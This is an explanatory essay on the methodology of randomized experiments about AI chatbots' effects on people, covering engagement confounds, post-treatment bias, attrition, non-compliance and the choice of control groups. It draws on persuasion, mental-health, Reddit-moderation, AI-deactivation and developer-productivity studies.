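In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) changed the length and speed of an AI's replies while the number of turns (a participant's message plus the reply) stayed almost the same. They had AI models argue for policies in text chats, and in one condition they limited the AI to the speed and message length of elite human debaters. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55 and took 92 seconds instead of less than one. Conversations lasted 6.4 turns with these limits and 6.5 without them, but the limited AI was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive. It did no better than debaters who had received coaching, although the debaters' conversations were shorter, at 4.7 turns.

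So the AI's advantage didn't come from keeping people for more turns, but it might have come from the amount of text, since the full-speed AI sent each person roughly 1,900 words and the limited one about 350. Participants also enjoyed the slower chats less, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and must have spent around ten minutes of each one waiting.

### When engagement is part of the effect

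When researchers cause one group to spend more time than the other, for example by giving the control group a shorter task, the difference is usually a confound. It isn't one for a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet, because the difference in time is part of what the campaign is comparing. Participants may also choose to keep talking to one chatbot longer than another. That extra time is a consequence of how the chatbot behaves, so equalizing it removes part of the effect.

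Two hypothetical chatbots, Plain and Lively, make the same case for a congestion charge. Each turn with either raises users' average rating of the charge by half a point. People get bored with Plain and stop after four turns, so their average rating rises by 2 points, but they enjoy Lively and stay for eight turns, so it rises by 4. An experiment that lets people stop when they like will find Lively 2 points more persuasive, while one that stops everyone after four turns will find no difference.

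Both results are correct. A campaign would gain the 2-point difference by replacing Plain with Lively, and a regulator should worry about that difference too, because keeping people talking is a way of persuading them. The null result shows that, message for message, Lively is no more persuasive than Plain. A psychologist who claims that humour makes an argument more convincing needs the second experiment, but a developer couldn't use it to show that Lively is no more persuasive than Plain in ordinary use.

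The researchers could also have made the lengths equal by having everyone continue for eight turns, but people who were already tired of Plain might then have turned against the charge out of irritation.

### Why adjusting for length afterwards fails

If participants can talk for as long as they like, controlling for conversation length in the analysis biases the comparison between conditions, because the treatment affects how long they talk.

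Suppose researchers assign 100 people to Plain and 100 to Lively. Half of each group care about transport policy and would rate the charge at 70 after talking with Plain. The other half would rate it at 50. This time, Lively raises everyone's rating by 4 points more than Plain does, and conversation length has no effect on ratings. In the Plain group, only the people who care have long conversations, while in the Lively group half of the others do too.

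| | Plain | Lively | Lively minus Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 (100 people) | 64 (100 people) | +4 |
| Long conversations | 70 (50 people) | 67.3 (75 people) | −2.7 |
| Short conversations | 50 (50 people) | 54 (25 people) | +4 |

A standard regression that controls for whether conversations were long or short estimates Lively's effect at about −0.3 points, even though Lively helped every person by 4 points. The estimate is also wrong for the part of the effect that doesn't operate through conversation length, since in this example that part is the full 4 points.

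The long talkers in the two groups differ. Everyone who talked for long with Plain cares about transport, but only two thirds of Lively's long talkers do. Caring adds 20 points to a rating, so the comparison gives 4 − 20 × ⅓ = −2.7. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) derive a general version of this sum in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. The measured difference equals the true effect plus the effect of each hidden trait multiplied by its imbalance between the groups. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Researchers who had asked about transport beforehand could also adjust for it, but to remove the bias they would need to have measured every trait that affects both length and ratings.

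The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals, published from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them (46.7%), researchers controlled for a variable the treatment could have affected or dropped participants based on one. In nine articles, the researchers' own analyses showed that the treatment had affected the variable. Adjusting for variables measured before the treatment is fine and often makes the estimate more precise.

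Dropping people who sent fewer than three messages has the same flaw, although it looks like ordinary data cleaning. So does analysing an outcome that exists only for people who responded. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials received emails asking about voter ID laws. They answered 70.5% of those from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. Comparing these response rates is sound, but comparing how friendly the answers were is not, because the officials who answer a Latino name may be friendlier to begin with. Comparing the warmth of users' tenth messages to two chatbots has the same problem, since many users will never send a tenth.

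### Setting the length in advance

Researchers who want equal engagement have to arrange it before the conversation starts, most simply by fixing its duration. A ten-minute timer equalizes time but not the number of messages, because some people type faster, and anyone who finishes in four minutes has to fill the other six.

A minimum number of turns is less intrusive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) required two turns, allowed ten and paid the same fee whatever the length. Participants averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes, so most of the conversation was voluntary. A minimum that low screens out empty conversations but still lets length vary with the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) required 7 to 20 turns in each of twelve sessions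 over three weeks, which guarantees substantial exposure to the AI. But people can meet a high minimum by typing "ok", and those who find it tedious may leave the study, which replaces an engagement confound with a dropout problem.

The third option is to pay participants to stay. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a $10 bonus for completing all twelve sessions. Such a bonus keeps people in the study without dictating what they write, but the study then estimates the effect on people who have a financial reason to stay. In reporting their 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. If they are right, a paid experiment can accurately estimate an effect that few people would experience outside the study.

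The best way to study the effect of conversation length itself is to randomize it. Researchers could assign people to Plain or Lively and, separately, to stop after four turns or eight, so that every comparison is between randomly assigned groups. This needs more participants, and it measures the effect of a length that researchers impose, which may differ from the effect of one that people choose. For most claims about how an AI affects its users, it seems better to let people choose the length in the main comparison and add versions with limited turns to explain the result.

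### When one group loses more people

Dropout, also called attrition, can bias results as much as a bad adjustment. Differential attrition, or unequal dropout between conditions, can undo the balance that randomization created. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, ran standard social psychology tasks online and saw 30% to 50% of participants quit. They then showed that ignoring this dropout can produce false findings, including that imagining putting on eyeliner makes people lose weight.

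*Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* (Collins) describes an experiment in which people who wrote about eyeliner appeared to weigh about 23 pounds less than people who wrote about aftershave. Many participants had quit on seeing their topic. Of those who stayed, 43% were women in the eyeliner group and 30% in the aftershave group, and women weigh less on average. That result is implausible, but another of the experiments produced a plausible one. Zhou and Fishbach asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them write an explanation of it, and then asked everyone again. Writing seemed to increase support for restrictions, but 36% of the people asked to write had quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody had left the control group.

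A chatbot study with a no-interaction control has much the same structure, because one group has to write and the other doesn't. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in Ruth's group would rate the congestion charge at 70 and 50 would rate it at 30, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. If 20 of the opponents get tired of hearing the case for the charge and leave, the average among those who remain is 55. The full control group averages 50, so the chatbot appears to have raised ratings by 5 points. Subtracting each person's rating from before the chat would remove the error in this example, but it wouldn't help if the people who left were also the ones the chatbot would have made more opposed to the charge.

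Dropout can bias a comparison even when both groups lose people at the same rate. For example, women could leave one group and men the other. Researchers should therefore also check whether the people who remain in each group had similar characteristics at the start, although this check can't detect differences in characteristics they didn't measure.

It is better to prevent dropout. Zhou and Fishbach halved it, according to Collins, by telling people how important it was not to quit midway and having them type out a promise to answer open-ended questions. Researchers can also put the tedious part before random assignment, since anyone who leaves at that stage can't unbalance the groups. Hackenburg and colleagues required a writing test before assignment in their 2025 experiments, and afterwards lost only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants. Because those losses differed somewhat between conditions,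 they repeated the analysis with each missing final opinion replaced by the person's opinion from before the chat, and the main results held. This assumes that the conversation had no effect on anyone who left, which is sensible but isn't the worst case.

### Attrition in a three-week trial

Long studies lose more people, and their dropout figures can be hard to compare. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants talked with one of three versions of an AI or had no AI. Attrition was 15.7% in the AI arms and 10% in the no-AI arm. But "completing" meant finishing all twelve sessions in the AI arms, and only filling in the first and last surveys in the no-AI arm. Losing 1.4% of people at each session would produce the 15.7%. Someone in an AI arm who skipped the ninth session but answered the final survey would count as a dropout, so the share of missing outcomes in those arms could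 be well below 15.7%.

Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in attrition across conditions (chi-squared = 2.05, p = 0.36). Their methods section doesn't name the groups in this test, but that statistic gives that p-value only if the test compared three groups. The trial had four arms, so the test most likely compared the three AI arms and left out the no-AI arm. That would support the comparisons between versions of the AI, which are the main ones in the study, but not the comparisons with no AI. If the 1,400 recruits were split evenly between the arms, testing 15.7% against 10% directly would give p of about 0.008, though the two percentages measure different things.

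The researchers handled missing data with full-information maximum likelihood, which uses whatever answers each person gave. It assumes that, given those answers, people with missing outcomes are like those without. It would fail if people left because of something their earlier answers didn't reflect.

Trimming bounds instead assume that anyone who would stay in the study with the AI would also stay without it. The following calculation is only an illustration, and treats the two attrition rates as if they both measured missing final outcomes. It uses invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 54 in the AI group, 50 in the control group and a standard deviation of 20.

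1. Of every 1,000 people assigned to each group, 843 remain with the AI and 900 without it.
2. So 57 of the 900 in the control group are people who would have left if they had been assigned to the AI. That is 6.3% of them, and nobody knows which ones.
3. If they are the 57 with the highest ratings, removing them lowers the control average to about 47.3 (assuming a bell-shaped distribution), and the effect becomes 54 − 47.3 = 6.7.
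4. If they are the 57 with the lowest ratings, the control average rises to about 52.7 and the effect becomes 1.3.

The effect on people who would stay in either condition therefore lies between 1.3 and 6.7 points, before accounting for sampling error. Both bounds are positive, but if the apparent effect had been 2 points, they would have been −0.7 and 4.7, and the effect could have been zero or negative.

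Much depends on the assumption. An enjoyable chatbot or a completion bonus might keep some people in the study who would have dropped out of a control condition that gave them nothing to do. Without the assumption, researchers can still fill in every missing rating with 0 or 100, whichever is worse for the conclusion. In this example, that gives a range from −9.5 to 16.2, which is nearly useless. With only 3.5% missing from each group, as in the worst of the 2025 persuasion experiments, the same method would still leave a 9-point effect above 5 points.

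When dropout is equal across conditions, there is nobody to trim and the bounds shrink to a single number. That number depends on the assumption that the same people would have stayed in either condition. A 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues came close to this case. They asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of roughly 4,000 answered. Return rates did not differ between those who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human, and the AI's advantage remained under both bounding and reweighting.

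### People who never start talking

Some participants stay in a study but never take up the treatment, which researchers call non-compliance. Comparing only those who took it up with the control group would repeat the error of selecting people by something that happened after assignment. An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the condition they were assigned to, whether or not they complied. It keeps the balance that randomization created and measures the effect of offering the AI.

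That effect is smaller than the effect of using the AI, because it averages in people on whom the offer was wasted. If those people are unaffected and nobody in the control group gets the treatment, then

intention-to-treat effect = compliance rate × effect on compliers

where compliers are people who take up the treatment when researchers offer it. Dividing by the compliance rate gives the complier effect. If an offer reduces loneliness by 3 points on average and 60% of people take it up, the conversation reduces loneliness by 3 / 0.6 = 5 points among those who have it.

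*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Reddit, a large discussion site, with unpaid volunteers rather than paid survey respondents. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven communities and invited people to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour online. Each person had written a comment that moderators had removed and a classifier had rated as toxic. Those who consented were randomly assigned either to one of five chatbot conditions, which used approaches such as storytelling and appeals to community norms, or to a control group that the bot did not contact again.

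The study ran in two waves. In the first, the invitation mentioned the participant's removed comment, and the chatbot opened by asking why they had written it. Many participants found that condescending, so the second wave used a friendlier, more general invitation and friendlier, more general chatbots.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| Consented | 396 (20%) | 497 (9%) |
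| Assigned to control | 91 | 249 |
| Assigned to a chatbot | 305 | 248 |
| Answered the chatbot (inferred) | 272 (89%) | 185 (75%) |
| Effect of assignment on having another comment removed, in percentage points (95% interval) | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | +0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) |

Overall, about 83% of the people assigned to a chatbot replied to the opening question. This figure is inferred from the analyses of conversation quality, for which Foote and colleagues left out people who never replied. The median conversation had three messages from each side, far fewer than in the paid persuasion experiments, although the topics and participants were also very different.

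Over the following four weeks, the chatbots had no significant effect on any outcome, including how toxic people's comments were, how much they commented and whether moderators removed another of their comments. For comment removal, dividing by the compliance rate gives an estimated effect among compliers of about −2.7 percentage points in the first wave (interval roughly −15 to 9) and +0.3 in the second (roughly −11 to 11). The division enlarges the uncertainty along with the effect, so it can't turn a null result into a significant one. The intervals are wide enough to include a useful reduction.

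Even the estimate of the complier effect is unreliable here, because it assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it. In the first wave, the bot's opening message quoted the removed comment to its writer. Someone could read that, feel ashamed or angry, and behave differently without replying. Counting only longer conversations as compliance would make the assumption even less plausible, because people who sent one or two messages would then count as untreated. Researchers could instead give the control group a placebo chat, which shows who in that group would have replied.

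Everyone in both the control and chatbot groups had agreed to take part, so the 88% who never consented limit how widely the result applies but don't bias the comparison. Both groups had also received the same invitation, which in the first wave told them that an algorithm had flagged their comment as toxic. Any effect of that news cancels out, and the experiment measures what the chatbot added to it. Attrition was minimal, with toxicity scores missing for only 8 of the 893 participants, because Foote and colleagues took the outcomes from Reddit's records and didn't need anyone to come back for a survey.

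Without a control group, the study could easily have looked like a success. The share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% in the first wave to 34% in the second, and the share that were hostile fell from 29% to 11%. The friendlier chatbots may have caused some of this improvement. But 9% of the people invited to the second wave accepted, compared with 20% for the first, and those who accepted may have been easier to talk to.

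## No AI at all: doing nothing, waiting lists and giving up AI

The control group in the Reddit experiment received no further messages from the chatbot, which is the simplest kind of no-interaction control. Some researchers also give the control group a filler task, such as ten minutes of word puzzles, so that both groups reach the final questions after the same delay. Clinical researchers often put the control group on a waiting list to get the treatment after the trial. In studies of work, researchers may ban AI for some people or some tasks. In a deactivation experiment, some people who already use AI give it up for a while. They are the treated group, and the people who keep using AI are the controls.

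A filler task takes up the same amount of time as using the AI but doesn't cover the same topic. Ruth spends her ten minutes thinking about traffic, while the control group solves anagrams. The task can also have its own effect. If the puzzles bore people, a companion chatbot may appear to cheer up its users when it was only less boring.

### The case for comparing with nothing

The best argument for a no-interaction control is that many decisions are between AI and no AI. A school may be deciding whether to allow chatbots for homework, or a clinic may have nothing else to offer the people it turns away. Both need to know the total effect of offering the chatbot, whatever produces it. If a chatbot eases depression partly by giving people something to do every evening, the people who use it are still less depressed.

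Doing nothing also has no content that could affect the result, as a chat about holidays might. But comparing a chatbot with nothing measures the combined effect of everything the chatbot group received, so the chatbot can look useful even when a leaflet would have worked as well. ReachMD, a medical news site, describes a trial with 1,297 parents whose children were eligible for the HPV vaccine but were unvaccinated or had no known vaccination status. Some parents saw no message, some read their government's public health materials, and others talked with one of two versions of a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Both chatbots raised parents' immediate intention to vaccinate compared with no message. Neither did better than the government materials, which produced the largest gain (13.48 points) and were the only intervention that still had an advantage after 45 days.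 If the trial had used only the no-message control, its results would have been a reasonable argument for building the chatbot.

### Therabot and the waiting list

Therabot is a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, describe how they and others recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had Therabot and received prompts to use it, while the other 104 were on a waiting list. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, gives the average fall in depression scores:

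| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

People tend to answer an advertisement for treatment when they feel especially bad, and many then improve on their own. Without the waiting list, it would have been easy to credit Therabot with the full 6.13-point improvement, although people who were only waiting improved by 43% as much. The two groups improved by similar amounts between the fourth and eighth weeks (1.80 and 1.59 points), so nearly all of Therabot's advantage arose in the first four weeks.

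The cause of the 3.5-point difference is much harder to identify. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, lists three explanations that the trial's investigators suggest: Therabot draws on established psychotherapies, people could use it at any hour, and generative AI allows a personal, open-ended conversation. All three are plausible, but people on the waiting list lacked all of these things and also had no prompts, no daily activity and no reason to think that treatment had started. The trial therefore can't distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that a diary app with reminders would have worked as well.

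Being on a waiting list can also affect people differently from getting no treatment. Someone who expects treatment in two months has a reason to put off seeing a doctor or taking up running. Someone who answered an advertisement for an AI therapist and didn't get one may be disappointed. People may also keep describing themselves as unwell because their treatment is still to come. Each of these would reduce improvement in the control group and make the treatment look better, which fits the finding from psychotherapy research that effects tend to be larger against waiting lists than against no treatment.

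So Therabot's 3.5-point advantage over the waiting list may be too high an estimate even for the clinic with nothing else to offer. Without Therabot, its patients would have gone home with no promise of treatment, and some would have tried something else. If they had improved by 3.6 points that way, rather than the waiting list's 2.63, Therabot's advantage would be about 2.5 points. Nobody knows the true figure, because the trial had no group that received neither treatment nor a promise of it.

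A waiting list is easier to defend in an early trial. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) used one to test whether a therapy app for new mothers was feasible and showed preliminary signs of working. Another option is to include both a group that gets no AI and a group that gets a different AI. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in the questionnaires. This design measures both what each chatbot adds over questionnaires alone and what the therapy design adds over a chatbot that people could already use.

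### A year of Rosie against a book club

A trial of Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about maternal health, had a stronger control and ran much longer. According to Gallagher, it enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half had access to Rosie, and the other half joined a children's book club, which sent them a book every month and let them contact the study staff.

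After twelve months the two groups hardly differed. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the Rosie group scored 0.23 points lower (95% interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher). On the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, it scored 0.10 points higher (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). Lack of use doesn't explain this, since 98% of the Rosie group asked the chatbot at least one question, encouraged by a payment of $0.50 per question, up to $45.

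The two trials cannot show that the benefit of chatbots disappears once the control is good enough, because they also differed in the chatbot, the participants and the length. The Rosie investigators thought that their control might have narrowed the difference, because free books and friendly staff may help a tired parent too. But the median PHQ-9 score at the start of their trial was 3.0, so at least half of the participants could not have improved by 3.5 points even if every symptom had vanished. Rosie might therefore have shown no benefit against a waiting list either.

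The benefit sometimes persists when the control is better than a waiting list. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, describes an early trial in which students used the therapy chatbot Woebot for two weeks. Their depression fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who received only information, but anxiety didn't differ significantly between the groups.

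Even an active control such as the book club can leave the groups paying different amounts of attention to the topic being studied. Among participants who were pregnant when they enrolled, the Rosie group reported pregnancy complications at a rate 40% higher than the control group (interval 2% to 92%). The investigators suggest that this could be due to chance or an imbalance between the groups, but also that Rosie's users may have become more aware of symptoms or more likely to report them. People who spend a year asking a chatbot about their pregnancy will probably notice more symptoms than people who spend it reading picture books, which could make a harmless chatbot look harmful.

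### Giving up AI for two weeks

Trials like these give AI to people who may not have used it much before. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead took it away from regular users. The study recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. Most used it for practical purposes, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

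The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Among those who finished, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. Everyone answered surveys before, during and at the end of the two weeks, and the researchers invited them to take another survey two weeks later.

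The table gives the effect of fourteen days without AI compared with one day, in standard deviations of each outcome at the start.

| Outcome | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness, two weeks later | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
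| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The effects on loneliness are small. If loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, giving up AI would lower them by about 2 points during the two weeks and 3 points afterwards. This difference is weak evidence that the effect grew. The first figure is an average over the whole two weeks, while the second comes from the 442 people who answered the later survey. The intervals implied by the p-values, roughly −0.19 to −0.01 and −0.30 to −0.03 standard deviations, also overlap almost entirely.

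Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI displaces small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In about 8% of the fourteen-day group's written comments, people said they had turned to others for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. In daily reports, the gap in time spent socializing also widened over the two weeks, although the average difference wasn't significant (p = 0.08). If AI displaces these exchanges, people who use it most each day should gain most from stopping, but daily use made no difference to the effect. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more.

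### What one day without AI can equalize

Zhao and colleagues had the control group give up AI for one day to reduce demand effects and differential attrition, although this slightly weakened the contrast between the groups. If the controls had carried on as usual, they would have known that they were the comparison group. Both groups signed up to give up AI, installed the same blocker, went without AI for at least a day and answered the same questions about their social lives, so someone in the one-day group could reasonably think that their day without AI was the treatment.

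The one-day control can't make the groups blind, though. By the final survey, one group had just spent two weeks without AI, and the other had been using it again for thirteen days. Participants who had heard that screens make people lonely could guess which group was expected to feel better. In terms of the earlier equation, the one-day control should bring D(AI) and D(control) closer together, but it doesn't guarantee that they are equal.

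The study's evidence on how much guessing mattered is mixed. Two weeks after it ended, the fourteen-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (−0.43 standard deviations), but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who chose to share them showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. People who overstate how much they have cut down on AI might also overstate how much better they feel. However, the two results could both be correct, because the records covered only ChatGPT and only volunteers. Giving up AI also had no significant effect on mood or general well-being, which suggests that guessing mattered less, since participants trying to please the researchers would probably have claimed to be happier as well as less lonely.

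The difference in payment is more of a problem. People in the fourteen-day group earned an $80 bonus if they complied, and the controls earned $5.71. Everyone joined knowing they might be paid $40 a week, so some controls may have been disappointed, much like people on a waiting list. Nobody could have received the full $80 before the two weeks were over, because it depended on compliance, so spending it can't explain much of the effect during that time. The money might have helped afterwards, when the estimated effect on loneliness was larger. The researchers could have removed this difference by paying the controls the same total for some other task.

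The money may also explain why more of the controls dropped out, even though they had the easier assignment. Among the controls, 26% didn't complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. A reanalysis that gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out produced similar results, but it could account only for characteristics the researchers had measured.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure how thirteen more days without AI affect people who are used to having it. That effect isn't necessarily equal and opposite to the effect of starting to use AI. Someone who stops after two years has to rebuild old habits and fill the time they used to spend with AI, and they may find the change interesting for the first two weeks.

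### Developers who won't work without AI

Zhao and colleagues had to exclude anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week. In software development, such refusals have become common enough to spoil an experiment. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to repeat its study of experienced open-source programmers (METR, 2026).

In both experiments, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly allowed AI for some tasks and banned it for others, and the developers recorded how long each one took. In the first experiment, with tools from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39% longer). The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers returned from the first experiment, and their tasks took 18% less time when AI was allowed (interval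 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval 15% less to 9% more).

METR regards these figures as unreliable, and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

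Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, six of them would take 9.5 hours each and the other four would take 2 hours each, so AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 65, a saving of 35%. If the developer holds back the four tasks on which AI helps most, to avoid having to do them without it, the experiment will find a saving of 5%. The randomization is sound and 5% is correct for the six submitted tasks, but METR can't work out the saving on the missing four by analysing those six.

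Selection also happened after assignment, through differential attrition among tasks, which is worse because it can bias the comparison even for the tasks that developers submitted. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had banned AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. METR also had trouble measuring time, because developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited.

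METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. In effect, researchers have to pay people to work without AI, and to pay them more as they come to rely on it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It could also set everyone the same tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the experiment would no longer measure their real work. Or it could ban AI entirely for some developers and allow it for others. Developers could then no longer choose between tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join. Under any of these designs, the developers who gain most from AI would still be the least willing to show how they work without it.

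### Control groups that use AI anyway

Other participants agree to the ban and then break it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task. One interviewee said that a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug, whereas a control group with internet access can easily open a chatbot. Researchers call such use contamination. A related problem is spillover, when people in the control group learn from classmates or colleagues who have the AI.

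Contamination, when people in the control group use AI anyway, usually shrinks the measured effect. This may do little harm in a study of a coding assistant, but in a study of dangerous abilities it makes the AI look safer than it is. If such a study finds that AI gave people little help with a harmful task, the AI may have been useless or both groups may have used AI.

The interviewees' suggestions include blocking sites, lending participants restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart and offering an amnesty at the end so people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. They also mention removing people who broke the rules, which needs more care. Suppose AI raises everyone's score by 10 points. Without it, 75 people in a control group of 100 would score 60, and the other 25, who find the task hard, would score 40. The 25 cheat and score 50. Removing them leaves the control group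 with an average of 60, when it would have averaged 55 if nobody had cheated.

- The AI group averages 65 and an honest control group would have averaged 55, so the true effect is 10.
- If the researchers keep the cheats, the control group averages 57.5 and the measured effect is 7.5.
- If they remove the cheats, the control group averages 60 and the measured effect is 5.

Excluding people who cheated makes the error worse here, because it removes the weakest people from the control group only. It is better to keep everyone and record who used AI. Everyone in the AI group used it and a quarter of the control group did, so assignment changed AI use by 75 percentage points. Dividing 7.5 by 0.75 recovers the 10 points. This is the complier calculation from the Reddit experiment with cheating added, and it depends on knowing how many people cheated. Strong incentives make that number harder to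 establish. Paskov and colleagues note that paying for good performance brings a study closer to real life but also gives the control group more reason to cheat.

### No AI or usual practice

Even participants who obey a ban on AI may still use it, because search engines and word processors now have AI built in. Researchers therefore have to decide which tools the ban covers. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues made a similar point about studies of Copilot, a coding assistant, since programmers already had autocomplete before it arrived. Control groups in uplift studies have had basic internet search, other software or access to human experts, and researchers may describe any of these conditions as working without AI.

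People also change as they use AI. A programmer who has used it every day for two years may be slower without it than one who never had it. Comparing that programmer's work with and without AI then measures how much the programmer has come to depend on AI as well as how much it helps, and the measured benefit could grow from year to year even if the AI stayed the same. The people around the participants also still use AI. In the deactivation experiment, participants asked friends and colleagues for help, and some of those friends may have used a chatbot to find the answer. Two weeks without AI in 2026 therefore can't recreate life before chatbots or show what would happen if everyone stopped at once.

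Researchers can instead compare a new AI with usual practice, meaning whatever people would do without the study, including using the AI they already use. Suppose people score 50 on a task without AI, 65 with existing AI and 70 with a new model, and 80% of them already use existing AI. The average score under usual practice is then 62.

| Comparison | Control average | Effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
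| No AI | 50 | 20 |
| Usual practice, when 10% use existing AI | 51.5 | 18.5 |
| Usual practice, when 80% use existing AI | 62 | 8 |

The 8 points is the relevant number for a company or regulator deciding whether to release the new model, because people would still have their current AI if the release were blocked. The 20 points would matter for a ban on all AI, or for people who would otherwise have no AI.

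Usual practice has a serious weakness of its own as a control condition, because it changes over time. In the table, the new model's effect falls from 18.5 points to 8 only because more people have adopted its predecessors. A regulator who approves each model because it adds little to the last could approve a large increase in dangerous ability without ever seeing a large effect. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. A no-AI group helps to reveal the accumulated change, although its members are also changing and becoming harder to recruit.

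For most decisions about a particular product, usual practice still seems the better main comparison, since few of those decisions would leave people with no AI at all. But it only works if researchers record which tools the control group used and how often. People following "usual practice" may have barely tried a chatbot in a 2024 study but may refuse to work without one in a 2026 study.

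## A conversation about something else

When the control group has no AI, an effect may come from the chatbot's arguments or just from having used a chatbot. An off-topic chat helps separate the two. In an off-topic control group, Ruth would have chatted with the same model for the same ten minutes, but about holidays instead of the congestion charge. Any effects of chatting with an AI about any subject, such as tiring people or cheering them up, would then occur in both groups.

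The groups still differ in more than the arguments. People who chat about holidays don't think about traffic or state a view on the charge, and they have less reason to guess that the researchers expect their rating to change.

### Conspiracy theories, cats and firefighters

Persuasion researchers know this control best from work on conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one sentence, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who gave a rating of at least 50.

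The first experiment had 774 such people. About 60% of them exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that tried to talk them out of their theory. The rest had three rounds on one of three other subjects: the American medical system, whether cats or dogs are better, or their experiences with firefighters. Everyone then rated the same sentence again. A second experiment followed nearly the same procedure. The same researchers repeated the comparison in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the same three control topics.

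| Experiment | Fall in belief after arguing with the AI | Fall after an off-topic chat | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 21% | 1% | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) |
| Second, 2024 | 19% | 3% | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Repeat, 2026 | 18% | 2% | 13.1 (9.7 to 16.5) |

In the first experiment, belief did not change significantly between the end of the chat and follow-ups ten days and two months later. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

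The small falls in the control groups matter because the researchers selected participants who believed strongly. People who give a high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time, since part of the first rating was chance. This effect, called regression to the mean, would make any treatment for strong believers look somewhat effective. It is clearer in another result from the first experiment, where participants also rated fifteen well-known conspiracy theories. For theories that a participant had rated above 50, belief fell by 9.4 points after the AI's arguments and by 3.3 points after chats about cats, firefighters or the medical system, so about a third of the 9.4-point fall had nothing to do with the arguments.

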